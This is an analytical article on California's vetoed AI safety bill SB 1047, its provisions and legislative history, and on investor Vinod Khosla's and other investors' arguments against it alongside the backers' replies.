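# Vinod Khosla's attacks on California's AI safety bill SB 1047 and Senator Scott Wiener

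## What SB 1047 would have required and how it was vetoed

In late October 2024 the investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, called the California state senator Scott Wiener "clueless" about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Wiener had written the AI safety bill SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed about a month earlier.

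Wiener is a Democrat from San Francisco, known until then mostly for housing law. In California the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and the outside groups that help shape it and lobby for it are its sponsors. Wiener's office named three sponsors in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California, an economic policy group. They did not all back the bill for the same reason. Teri Olle of Economic Security California complained of a market "dominated by a handful of corporate actors" and wanted public computing power, while the Action Fund's Nathan Calvin spoke of avoiding AI's "most severe risks".

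The bill dealt with frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which usually cost a great deal to train. Much of the dispute was over whom it would apply to.

### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and with computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Salaries and data did not count toward the $100 million. When Wiener introduced the bill, his office described a system of this size as substantially more powerful than any then in existence.

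From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, would have reset the computing threshold every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. Only the legislature could therefore have extended the bill to models below the cost threshold, however far officials lowered the computing threshold.

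A second pair of thresholds would have applied to fine-tuning, which means adjusting a trained model with additional data. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so the $10 million test would have mattered only once computing became cheap enough for that many operations to cost $10 million or less.

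The bill also had a category of "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Oddly, it included fine-tuned copies made with less computing than the threshold but at a cost above $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 would be neither a covered model nor a derivative. It is hard to tell whether the drafters meant this. The gap probably would have mattered less than it seems to, since the original developer would have had to consider in advance what other people might do to its model.

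### What a developer would have had to do

The duties all referred to "critical harm", the bill's term for the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. The definition covered:

- the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it;
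- other harms of comparable gravity.

The bill did not cover harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also did not cover deepfakes, biased decisions or lost jobs unless they led to a disaster of this size.

Before training began, the developer would have needed cybersecurity strong enough to prevent theft of the model, even by well-funded thieves. It would also have needed a written safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm, how the tests allowed for later modifications, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. Senior staff would have been responsible for carrying out the protocol. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request.

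The shutdown requirement, which drew a lot of attention, was narrower than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training of the model and the operation of every copy *controlled by the developer*. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run or modify, would not have needed the ability to switch off copies on other people's machines.

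Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement to the Attorney General, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights.

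Under the bill, developers could not have stopped employees from taking safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punished them for doing so. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on safety risks would have had the same protection. The bill would also have protected warnings about a company's smaller models, provided the company also had a covered model. Companies would have had to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

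The Attorney General would have been mainly responsible for enforcing the bill. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. It could also have asked a court for damages or an injunction. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had separate, lighter duties. They would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

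The last part of the bill concerned CalCompute, a proposed public cloud for researchers and startups. The bill would have created a 14-member consortium to design a framework for CalCompute and report by January 2026, and even that depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget. Wiener's press releases overstate this when they describe the bill as establishing CalCompute.

### Three developers under the bill

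A startup that trained its own model for $5 million, one-twentieth of the cost threshold, would have had no duties under the bill: no protocol, no audit and no statement to the Attorney General. Its cloud provider would not have had to check its identity either, because $5 million does not buy enough computing to train a covered model. In February, Wiener's office promised more broadly that there would be "no new obligations for startups". But the bill did not exempt startups as such, and one that spent $100 million on a training run would have had the same duties as Google.

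A second startup downloads a large open-weight model, one big enough to be covered, and spends $100,000 adapting it to legal work. It too has no duties under the bill. Calvin states in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning is not a "developer", and the bill's definitions confirm this. The company that published the model would have had to test for dangerous modifications before release. It could also have been liable if its model materially enabled a catastrophe after someone else had altered it, unless the wrongdoer could have done as much without the model. The bill could still have affected the second startup indirectly, because a publisher worried about liability might have kept its weights private, though how many would have done so is guesswork.

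Suppose a laboratory spends $200 million on computing for one training run, which buys about 2 × 10^26 operations. Every duty described above applies. The protocol, security measures and shutdown capability must be in place before the run starts, and the first signed statement is due within 30 days of release. If the laboratory breaks the rules and someone is hurt as a result, the civil penalty can reach $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones, plus any damages. This penalty does not apply if the violation causes no harm and poses no imminent threat to the public, but the Attorney General can still seek a court order.

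### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and for months it met almost no resistance in the legislature. According to the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it by 32 to 1 on 21 May. Opposition in the Assembly's committees grew over the summer, while investors circulated letters against the bill. The committee votes were 8 to 0 in June, 9 to 1 in early July and 11 to 3 on 15 August.

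That last committee passed the bill with a large set of amendments, which Wiener had accepted after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. Calvin's summary is that of an interested party, since he worked for a co-sponsor, but the final text agrees with it on the main changes:

| Subject | Before August | After August |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with the Board of Frontier Models overseeing it |
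| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" |
| Statements to the state | Under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties for developers | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent cost threshold | No duties below $10 million |

The change from "assurance" to "care" was substantive. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which compares a developer's conduct with what a sensible developer would have done in the circumstances. A company could meet that standard and still be wrong about its model. The amendments also removed a rule that would have required developers and cloud companies to charge uniform prices. They were stricter in one respect, since developers would have had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, which earlier versions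 of the bill required them to send only to the regulator.

After further amendments on 22 August, the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg on the evening of the Assembly vote, instead gave that vote as 41 to 9. Wiener's office gave it as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and gave the Senate vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), which names the members on each side, confirms the Assembly count of 48 to 16. The early counts probably differ because members may add or change votes after the first tally; the journal records such changes on several other bills that day.

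The bill reached Governor Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected above all to the thresholds. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a model operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. In his view, it imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

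Meeting these objections would have narrowed the bill in one way and widened it in another. Regulating by use would have freed some large models from the bill's duties, while regulating small but dangerous models would have meant giving up the $100 million floor that exempted the $5 million startup. In his veto message, Newsom warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" but did not mention startups. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress.

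In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Wiener summed up the governor's complaint as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and added that he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to amend the text. He has a point about the timing. On the substance, Newsom's case is stronger than Wiener allowed, since training cost is at best a rough proxy for danger. But a company could work out that cost before it started training, which would be hard to do for "actual risks".

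The legislature did not override the veto. An override would have taken two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had won 48. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he was enlisting experts to help the state, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The result was the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the group in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the narrower transparency bill that Wiener introduced the year after the veto.

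## Khosla's stake in AI and his views on regulating it

Khosla co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems in the 1980s. He now runs Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in young companies in return for a share of ownership. One of them is OpenAI, which trains models on the scale that SB 1047 addressed.

### The OpenAI investment

In 2019 Khosla Ventures paid $50 million for about 5 percent of OpenAI, at a valuation of $1 billion. Khosla said on stage in December 2023 that this was twice the size of any other initial investment he had made in 40 years (Mathews, 2023, *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line*). He also sent his fund's investors an apology saying he knew how "foolhardy" the deal looked (Lazarus, 2026, *OpenAI's original VC bet*).

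By late 2023 the holding was worth billions of dollars. OpenAI's valuation reached $780 billion in early 2026 (Gordon, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*). A 5 percent stake would be worth $39 billion at that valuation, but the firm's percentage has probably shrunk because OpenAI has sold many new shares since 2019.

Khosla Ventures reportedly raised another $405 million for the funding round that OpenAI announced on 2 October 2024, three days after Newsom's veto. The round totaled $6.6 billion, as O'Brien reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding* (2024), so the firm raised about 6 percent of it. Most or all of the $405 million came from other investors, who pooled it for this one deal, so it is a poor measure of how much of his own money Khosla had at risk. However, a firm that arranges such a pool usually takes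 a share of any profit.

Khosla's firm has also invested in AI companies other than OpenAI. It was an early investor in Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, and in the Japanese model developer Sakana AI, and it backed the robotics company Physical Intelligence, according to The Next Web's *Khosla Ventures, first backer of OpenAI, is raising up to $5.5bn* (2026).

### What the stake shows about motive

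The investment gave Khosla a reason to want OpenAI's costs low and its releases on time. It is harder to say how much SB 1047 threatened either. The maximum penalty for a first violation on a $200 million training run would have been $20 million. A 5 percent owner's share of that would have been $1 million, which is very little compared with a holding worth billions. Damages after a disaster could have cost far more, and so could the rule against releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. OpenAI opposed the bill. A typical early-stage startup, the kind of company Khosla's firm prefers, would have had no duties under it.

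Khosla's stake in OpenAI also doesn't establish whether his investment shaped his views on AI or followed from them. He says he first spoke publicly about AI in 2000, and by 2012 he was arguing that algorithms could do better than doctors. Someone who expects AI to give everybody nearly free medical care has a reason to oppose anything that might delay it, even without shares in OpenAI. According to Lazarus's summary of a podcast interview with Fortune's editor-in-chief, Khosla said he also backed the company because Google and the Chinese firm Baidu were racing ahead, and he did not want Chinese AI to dominate the West. But he gave that account about seven years after the deal, when his views on China were well known, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2019.

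Khosla does not always argue for his own financial interest. In an interview transcribed in Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), he proposed taxing capital gains at the same rate as ordinary income, which would be especially costly for successful investors like him. His stake in AI is a good reason to check his claims about regulating it against other evidence, but it does not prove that he doesn't believe them.

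### Effective altruism and the "doomers"

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and he returned within days. Mathews noted that investors' shares could easily have become worthless if Altman had not returned. Khosla admitted that his firm had invested without considering that a nonprofit board, rather than Altman, controlled the business.

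He blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the gravest dangers to humanity. In an article for The Information, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*, he warned that "academic talk of nonsensical existential risk" could destroy the potential of AI. He compared AI to the steam engine, which multiplied muscle power as AI would multiply expertise. The comparison supports his case about the benefits but has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. The board's reasons for dismissing Altman were also still unclear to the public. When Mathews asked Khosla about them on 1 December, he replied, "I can't talk about it."

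Khosla's ranking of risks is the most useful part of the article for understanding his later position. He ranked sentient AI destroying the world lowest, alongside an asteroid strike, as a "vanishingly small" risk. He considered biological warfare by America's adversaries a medium risk. The "large and looming" risks were a technologically superior China, cyberwars and AI that manipulates voters.

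This ranking overlaps with SB 1047 more than his attacks on the bill suggest. The bill's critical harms included biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure, neither of which requires a sentient machine. Only the provision on models acting with little human oversight came close to the scenario he dismissed, and it did not depend on sentience either. The real difference was that Khosla worried about what hostile states would do, while the bill dealt with what a developer's own model might enable.

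Khosla was blunter at a Fortune conference in San Francisco on 12 December 2023, where he said that "the doomers are focusing on the wrong risks" (Robison 2023, *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*). He again compared the chance of sentient AI killing humanity to that of an asteroid strike, and called the subject "sort of not worthy of a conversation". He said China was a greater risk by "orders of magnitude" and gave the example that it could use advanced AI to sway elections, with thousands of bots working on each voter.

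Reid Hoffman, another early investor in OpenAI, took a milder view when he spoke the same day. He agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks and that Altman's dismissal had been a failure of governance, but he wanted people to pay attention to the risks and take part in the debate about them.

### The argument with Marc Andreessen

After Elon Musk sued OpenAI, partly over its move away from open-source work, Khosla defended the company on X. Marc Andreessen, another prominent venture capitalist, whose firm would also oppose SB 1047, accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla replied on 2 March 2024, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). He added that AI mattered even more for national security because the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China.

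Andreessen replied by taking the comparison literally, to show that Khosla had not followed it through. If AI was like the atomic bomb, he argued, the laboratories ought to have security clearances, constant surveillance and armed guards. Instead he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed that China was already downloading American research every night. He did not want such security, and went on to call every part of the scenario absurd. AI was mathematics, he wrote, and companies of any size should be free to work on it.

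Khosla conceded part of this, agreeing that government help with cybersecurity "should be given and required" for all state-of-the-art AI. But he would not accept slower development, because he considered hostile states a far bigger danger. He had therefore endorsed compulsory protection for leading models seven months before he called Wiener clueless. SB 1047 would also have required developers to protect their models against well-funded thieves, but it would have left them to arrange that protection themselves.

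Khosla's opposition to open release suited OpenAI commercially, since the company sold access to its best models and kept the weights private. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined the argument to complain that some people were "heavily lobbying governments" to ban or limit open-source AI, and that some of them cited military and economic security. It is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive, but Khosla's view also follows from his belief about China. If American models give the United States a military and economic lead, publishing them gives away some of that lead.

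The weakness in that argument has since become clearer. Gordon reports that by March 2026 the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had released open models that came close to the leading American systems. Keeping American weights private may have slowed these developers, but powerful open models became available anyway.

### Two interviews around the veto

TIME interviewed Khosla in August 2024, while SB 1047 was going through the Assembly, and published the interview, *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI* (Rajvanshi, 2024), on 22 September, a week before the veto. The question about regulation concerned Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, and the published version does not mention SB 1047. Khosla said that "regulation has a role to play" and that how much and when were "critical nuances". He said the United States could not slow down and fall behind China,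 and that Europe had regulated itself out of the major technologies.

Khosla did approve of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which he called "a reasonably balanced one" that many people had helped to shape. The order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. SB 1047 used the same computing threshold, so Khosla had no objection in principle to singling out the largest models. But the order mostly required disclosure, whereas the bill could have stopped a release and made a developer pay damages.

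He was more moderate on safety itself than his insults suggest, though in the same interview he called the directors who had removed Altman "EA nuts" and "religious bigots". He wanted public money for university research to go above all to safety. He admitted that nobody could yet explain well enough how AI models work, but thought that requiring full explanations before deployment, which SB 1047 did not do, would be "going too far".

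Khosla also said he did not believe any major developer was ignoring safety research. He thought they did not share more of it because of commercial secrecy. That is a weak answer to the case for audits, because secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a developer is being careful. As a partial remedy, he offered Symbolica AI, a British startup working on models that would be explainable by design. He openly said that his firm had invested in it and that it might fail.

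In the interview Semafor published on 9 October, ten days after the veto, Khosla sounded less willing to have governments involved. Albergotti (2024), in *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact*, asked whether the public sector should help pay for huge data centres. Khosla answered that governments were too slow and could not hire the right people, when engineers three years past a doctorate were earning $1 million or more. He applied the same reasoning to regulation, saying that companies like those he backed changed their plans every six months and no government could change policy that often.

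This argument has some merit, because a regulator that does not understand the models will write bad rules or depend on the companies for advice. But it is strongest against detailed technical rules, and SB 1047 contained few of them because it left developers to write their own safety protocols. That reduced the problem, though the state would still have needed capable staff to reset the computing threshold and to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care.

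Khosla's own proposals have the same problem. In the Semafor interview he repeated that the United States should not allow "open sourcing of state-of-the-art models", though he would not restrict weaker ones. Someone would have to decide which models were state of the art and update that list as quickly as the industry advanced. If officials cannot keep up with AI well enough to regulate its safety, it is unclear how they could do this.

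### The race with China comes first

Across these statements, Khosla accepted a fair amount of government action, including federal reporting rules, compulsory protection for leading models, limits on publishing them, and public money for safety research. None of these measures would have let a regulator delay an American laboratory's release, and two were meant to protect American laboratories' lead. All his examples were federal, although he did not argue in either interview that states should stay out.

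Khosla's priorities are reasonable if the danger from China is orders of magnitude greater than the danger from the models themselves, because even a small delay would then reduce overall safety. But he asserted that ratio without showing how he reached it, and it matters less for some rules than for others. Better protection against theft, for example, makes sense whichever danger is greater.

Khosla still put the race with China first in March 2026. "We are in a techno-economic war with China," he told Fortune, adding that the winner would gain economic power and influence across the world. He was a critic of President Trump, whom he had accused in 2024 of "depraved values", but he said he "mostly" agreed with the administration's AI policy, and later in the same answer that he agreed with all of it. He thought the Biden administration had been "pretty good" too. Trump had revoked Biden's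 executive order in January 2025, so Khosla's praise for both suggests that he cared more about their shared aim of staying ahead of China than about the reporting rules he had once called balanced.

Khosla has been more willing to have governments deal with AI's economic effects. In the Fortune interview he predicted that AI would be able to do 80 percent of jobs by about 2030. He wanted to abolish income tax for people earning under $100,000 and raise taxes on capital gains to make up the lost revenue. He warned that voters would "revoke capitalism" if it left most of them behind. On 13 July 2026 he joined more than 200 economists and technology figures in signing a public letter that called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI, as Deutscher reported in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). The letter mainly concerns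 jobs and living standards and proposes no particular rule, so it is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about safety regulation.

Later that week, Moonshot's new open model, Kimi K3, reached the top of coding leaderboards within a day of its release. Trump's adviser David Sacks responded by warning against regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). Khosla blamed American immigration policy.

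## The investor campaign against the bill and its backers' answers

Other investors had been campaigning against SB 1047 for months before Khosla attacked Wiener in October 2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) reports that AI entrepreneurs were stepping up their efforts in early June, about two weeks after the Senate passed the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, became the bill's most prominent opponent. On 19 June its partner Anjney Midha argued against it in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) and urged people to phone their Assembly members. Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young companies, sent lawmakers an open letter the same month. About 140 AI startups signed it, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety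 bill* (2024).

Wiener replied to both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He complained that neither had sent him detailed proposals, although his office had approached Y Combinator the year before. The chief legal officer of a16z (2024) answered with a 14-page letter on 2 August. On 6 August the industry's trade body, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024), wrote to the chair of the Assembly committee that was about to amend the bill. OpenAI (2024) said on 21 August that it opposed the bill. On 12 September, after the legislature had passed the bill, NVCA (2024) asked Newsom to veto it.

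Wiener told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." Among AI researchers, the pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed it. Elon Musk backed the bill on 26 August, calling the decision "a tough call", although it would probably have applied to his own company xAI, as Hetzner (2024) noted in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*.

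### Would startups have had to comply?

Wiener answered the startups mainly by pointing to the $100 million cost threshold. He told a town hall that he was interested only in the "absolute largest models", according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

In its August letter, a16z called this threshold "largely meaningless". It claimed that even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, and cited companies in its own portfolio that had raised well over that amount. But a startup's funding also pays for salaries, data, failed experiments and smaller models, none of which counted toward the threshold. The firm named no startup that had trained a model above the threshold.

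The letter's argument about the future was better. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer at one-twentieth of the bill's computing threshold would cross it in just over two years. But the bill would not have applied until the developer also spent $100 million on a model, and as computing prices fell, that sum would have bought more computing.

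The firm also compared the computing threshold to export controls from the 1990s, which restricted the sale of supercomputers slower than a modern smartphone. The comparison doesn't work because those controls limited a machine's operations per second, whereas SB 1047 counted all the operations in a training run. At the 15.8 trillion operations per second that a16z cited, an iPhone 14 would take about 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

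Midha was also wrong to expect that better algorithms would bring more startups under the bill. He reasoned that smaller models would soon match the abilities of the largest ones, but a model that needed fewer operations would have been more likely to fall below the bill's threshold. His point supports Newsom's objection that the bill might miss dangerous small models, but it does not show that startups had anything to fear.

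Two of a16z's complaints were sound when the firm made them. The bill had no permanent cost threshold for fine-tuning, and the firm did not trust a new regulator with broad discretion over which models to cover. The final version of the bill largely resolved both complaints.

### Startups that build on other companies' models

Startups exempt from the bill's duties could still be affected through the companies that supplied their models. Many startups build on open-weight models because these are cheap and easy to adapt. Meta's Llama models had more than 300 million downloads by August 2024, and a Meta executive had warned Wiener that the bill would discourage open-weight releases, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Startups that used a closed model had a similar worry because, as a16z pointed out, they could suddenly lose access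 to it if the Attorney General obtained a court order to shut it down.

This argument is much better than the one about the threshold, because a company with a $5 million budget cannot train its own replacement for a model that Meta decides not to publish. But Wiener wrote in July 2024 that no publicly released model had yet used 10^26 operations, so startups could have kept using the models they already had. They would have suffered later, if publishers had kept their next, larger models private.

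Meta had an interest in predicting that outcome, but it also had a real reason to be cautious, because it could not control what others did with its models after release.

### Open-weight models and the shutdown rule

Y Combinator warned that the bill's "kill switch" could amount to a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Wiener replied that the shutdown requirement covered only models that developers still controlled. But a16z read the text as applying that limit to modified versions and not to the original model. The final text made clear that the limit applied to both.

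Lovely's *Lies and deception*, an attack on a16z's campaign, treats the kill-switch claim as simply false. That is a fair description of Wiener's intent and of the final bill, but a16z's lawyers had found a weakness in the earlier drafting. Their warning that hackers could exploit a kill switch was less convincing, because a laboratory that runs a model on its own machines can shut down the machines without building a hidden control into the model.

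Responsibility for later changes was the more serious difficulty for open-weight developers. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the copies. Because a company that keeps its model private can still correct a fault or block a user, the same duty of care would have been harder for an open-weight developer to meet.

Wiener offered the open-source community an advisory council and a seat on the regulator's board. These would have given it some influence without reducing anyone's liability, and a16z was right that the bill contained no specific protection for open models. But the inability to recall an open model is also a reason to take more care before releasing it. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its publisher would need to find out before release. Whether the bill treated open developers unfairly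 depends largely on how likely one thinks it is that a model could provide such help.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers took the lead in open models anyway, though the bill might have made this happen sooner.

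### Liability and the threat of prison

Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required developers to make statements to the state under penalty of perjury. Wiener called the claim a "scare tactic", since perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, not an honest mistake.

He was right, and a16z largely accepted his account of the law. It argued instead that company officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements about future risks, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements less useful to the state. The objection was reasonable, and the August amendments removed the perjury provision.

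The two sides disagreed more fundamentally over civil liability. Y Combinator wanted responsibility to rest "with those who abuse these tools, not with the developers who create them". Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told The Markup that "liability is alien to tech". He thought technology companies were unused to the responsibility that other manufacturers accept.

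Wiener answered that anyone harmed by an AI model, large or small, could already sue its developer for negligence. SB 1047 would have added lawsuits by the Attorney General against developers of the largest models. a16z replied by citing a rule that often prevents negligence claims where a contract governs the use of software. But that rule concerns "pure economic loss", so it would not stop a claim over deaths or injuries, which were central to the bill's definition of critical harm.

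Wiener also wrote, incorrectly, that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. In July, the bill still let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before any disaster. The Attorney General lost that power only in August, after a suggestion from the AI developer Anthropic, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Even after that change, the state could have acted against an imminent threat. So a16z was right that the bill created substantial new liability for the developers it covered, though not for a typical startup.

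Several opponents exaggerated what those developers would have to prove. Midha claimed they would need to show that their models "can't possibly" have dangerous uses. The bill required "reasonable assurance", which by its own terms did not mean certainty. NVCA's letter of 6 August quoted a demand that developers exclude any "hazardous capability". This wording seems to come from an older version of the bill, because a16z had quoted different text on the same subject four days earlier. NVCA's complaints had become very general by September, when its request for a veto mentioned compliance costs, uncertainty and liability without identifying any provision.

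### Would companies have left California?

Y Combinator argued that the bill would not apply to companies outside California and that this would give developers "a massive incentive" to leave. Wiener replied that it would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. A company that moved away would still have been covered unless it also gave up its customers in California, the world's fifth-largest economy.

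The lawyers at a16z could not find that condition in the text. They noted that courts normally presume a state's law applies only within its borders, so a developer might escape the bill by moving after all. They also argued that the bill would burden trade between states enough to violate the US Constitution. These arguments are in tension, since a law that stopped at the border would burden other states less, but lawyers often make alternative arguments in case one fails. The bill was vetoed, so no court had to rule on either.

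According to a16z, California ranked ninth for new technology businesses in 2023, and San Francisco and San Jose had recently lost technology jobs. NVCA reported that the state's AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, including $31 billion in 2024. It cited these figures to show how much California could lose, and warned that even a small exodus would reduce tax revenue. The figures also support the bill's backers, because they show that investors had kept choosing California despite its existing regulations.

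Wiener called the prediction of an exodus a "tired argument" (Fortune, 2024). He said people had made the same prediction about California's 2018 privacy law, and it had not come true. That is useful evidence about how readily companies threaten to leave, but the privacy law is not a close match, because SB 1047 could have stopped the release of a product in which a company had invested hundreds of millions of dollars.

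A company could also have stayed in California and withheld its newest model from people there. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, raised this possibility in a letter that OpenAI quoted. a16z noted that Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products in Europe because of its regulations. This seems a more realistic danger than a mass departure, although refusing to serve the home state of so many AI companies would also have been costly.

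### State or federal law

OpenAI's letter, by its chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, differed from the investors' letters. The company supported the bill's aim of developing frontier models safely but wanted the federal government to regulate them. Kwon argued that biological, chemical and nuclear threats were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them, and that states would compete for the few qualified staff. He said different rules in each state would also slow American companies in their competition with China. He was content for states to deal with deepfakes and biased hiring software.

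Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was nearly true, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety rules but not to the rules themselves. Wiener agreed that Congress would be the better place to regulate AI, but he didn't expect it to act. He wrote to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks.

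OpenAI and NVCA both cited Biden's executive order as evidence that federal regulation was under way. In remarks that Goldman quoted, Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was allied with one of the bill's sponsors, had already said that SB 1047 would turn safety testing into law, whereas a future administration could rescind an executive order. Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, five months after OpenAI's letter.

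The opponents' prediction of many different state laws has also started to come true. OpenAI (2025) repeated its warning about a "patchwork of state rules" in a letter to Newsom the following August. By 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had AI safety laws for frontier developers, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Scott Wiener's office. The cost to companies depends on how much the laws conflict, since a developer can use much of the same work to comply with three similar laws.

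### Khosla's place among the opponents

Khosla did not sign the letters from a16z, NVCA or OpenAI. A single officer of each organisation signed its letters on its behalf. NVCA claimed to represent hundreds of venture capital firms and their companies but named none, so its letters are not evidence of what Khosla Ventures thought. The firm's stake in OpenAI also does not make Kwon's letter for OpenAI a statement of Khosla's views.

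Khosla's known views were nevertheless closer to OpenAI's than to those of the other investors, since he supported Biden's order and put the race with China first. He and a16z disagreed about open-weight models: the firm considered pressure on open developers one of the bill's worst faults, while Khosla wanted to prevent the open release of state-of-the-art models. If the bill had persuaded Meta to keep its largest models private, he would have had reason to welcome that. It is therefore misleading to treat the investors as a bloc with a single argument.

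### SB 53 as a later comparison

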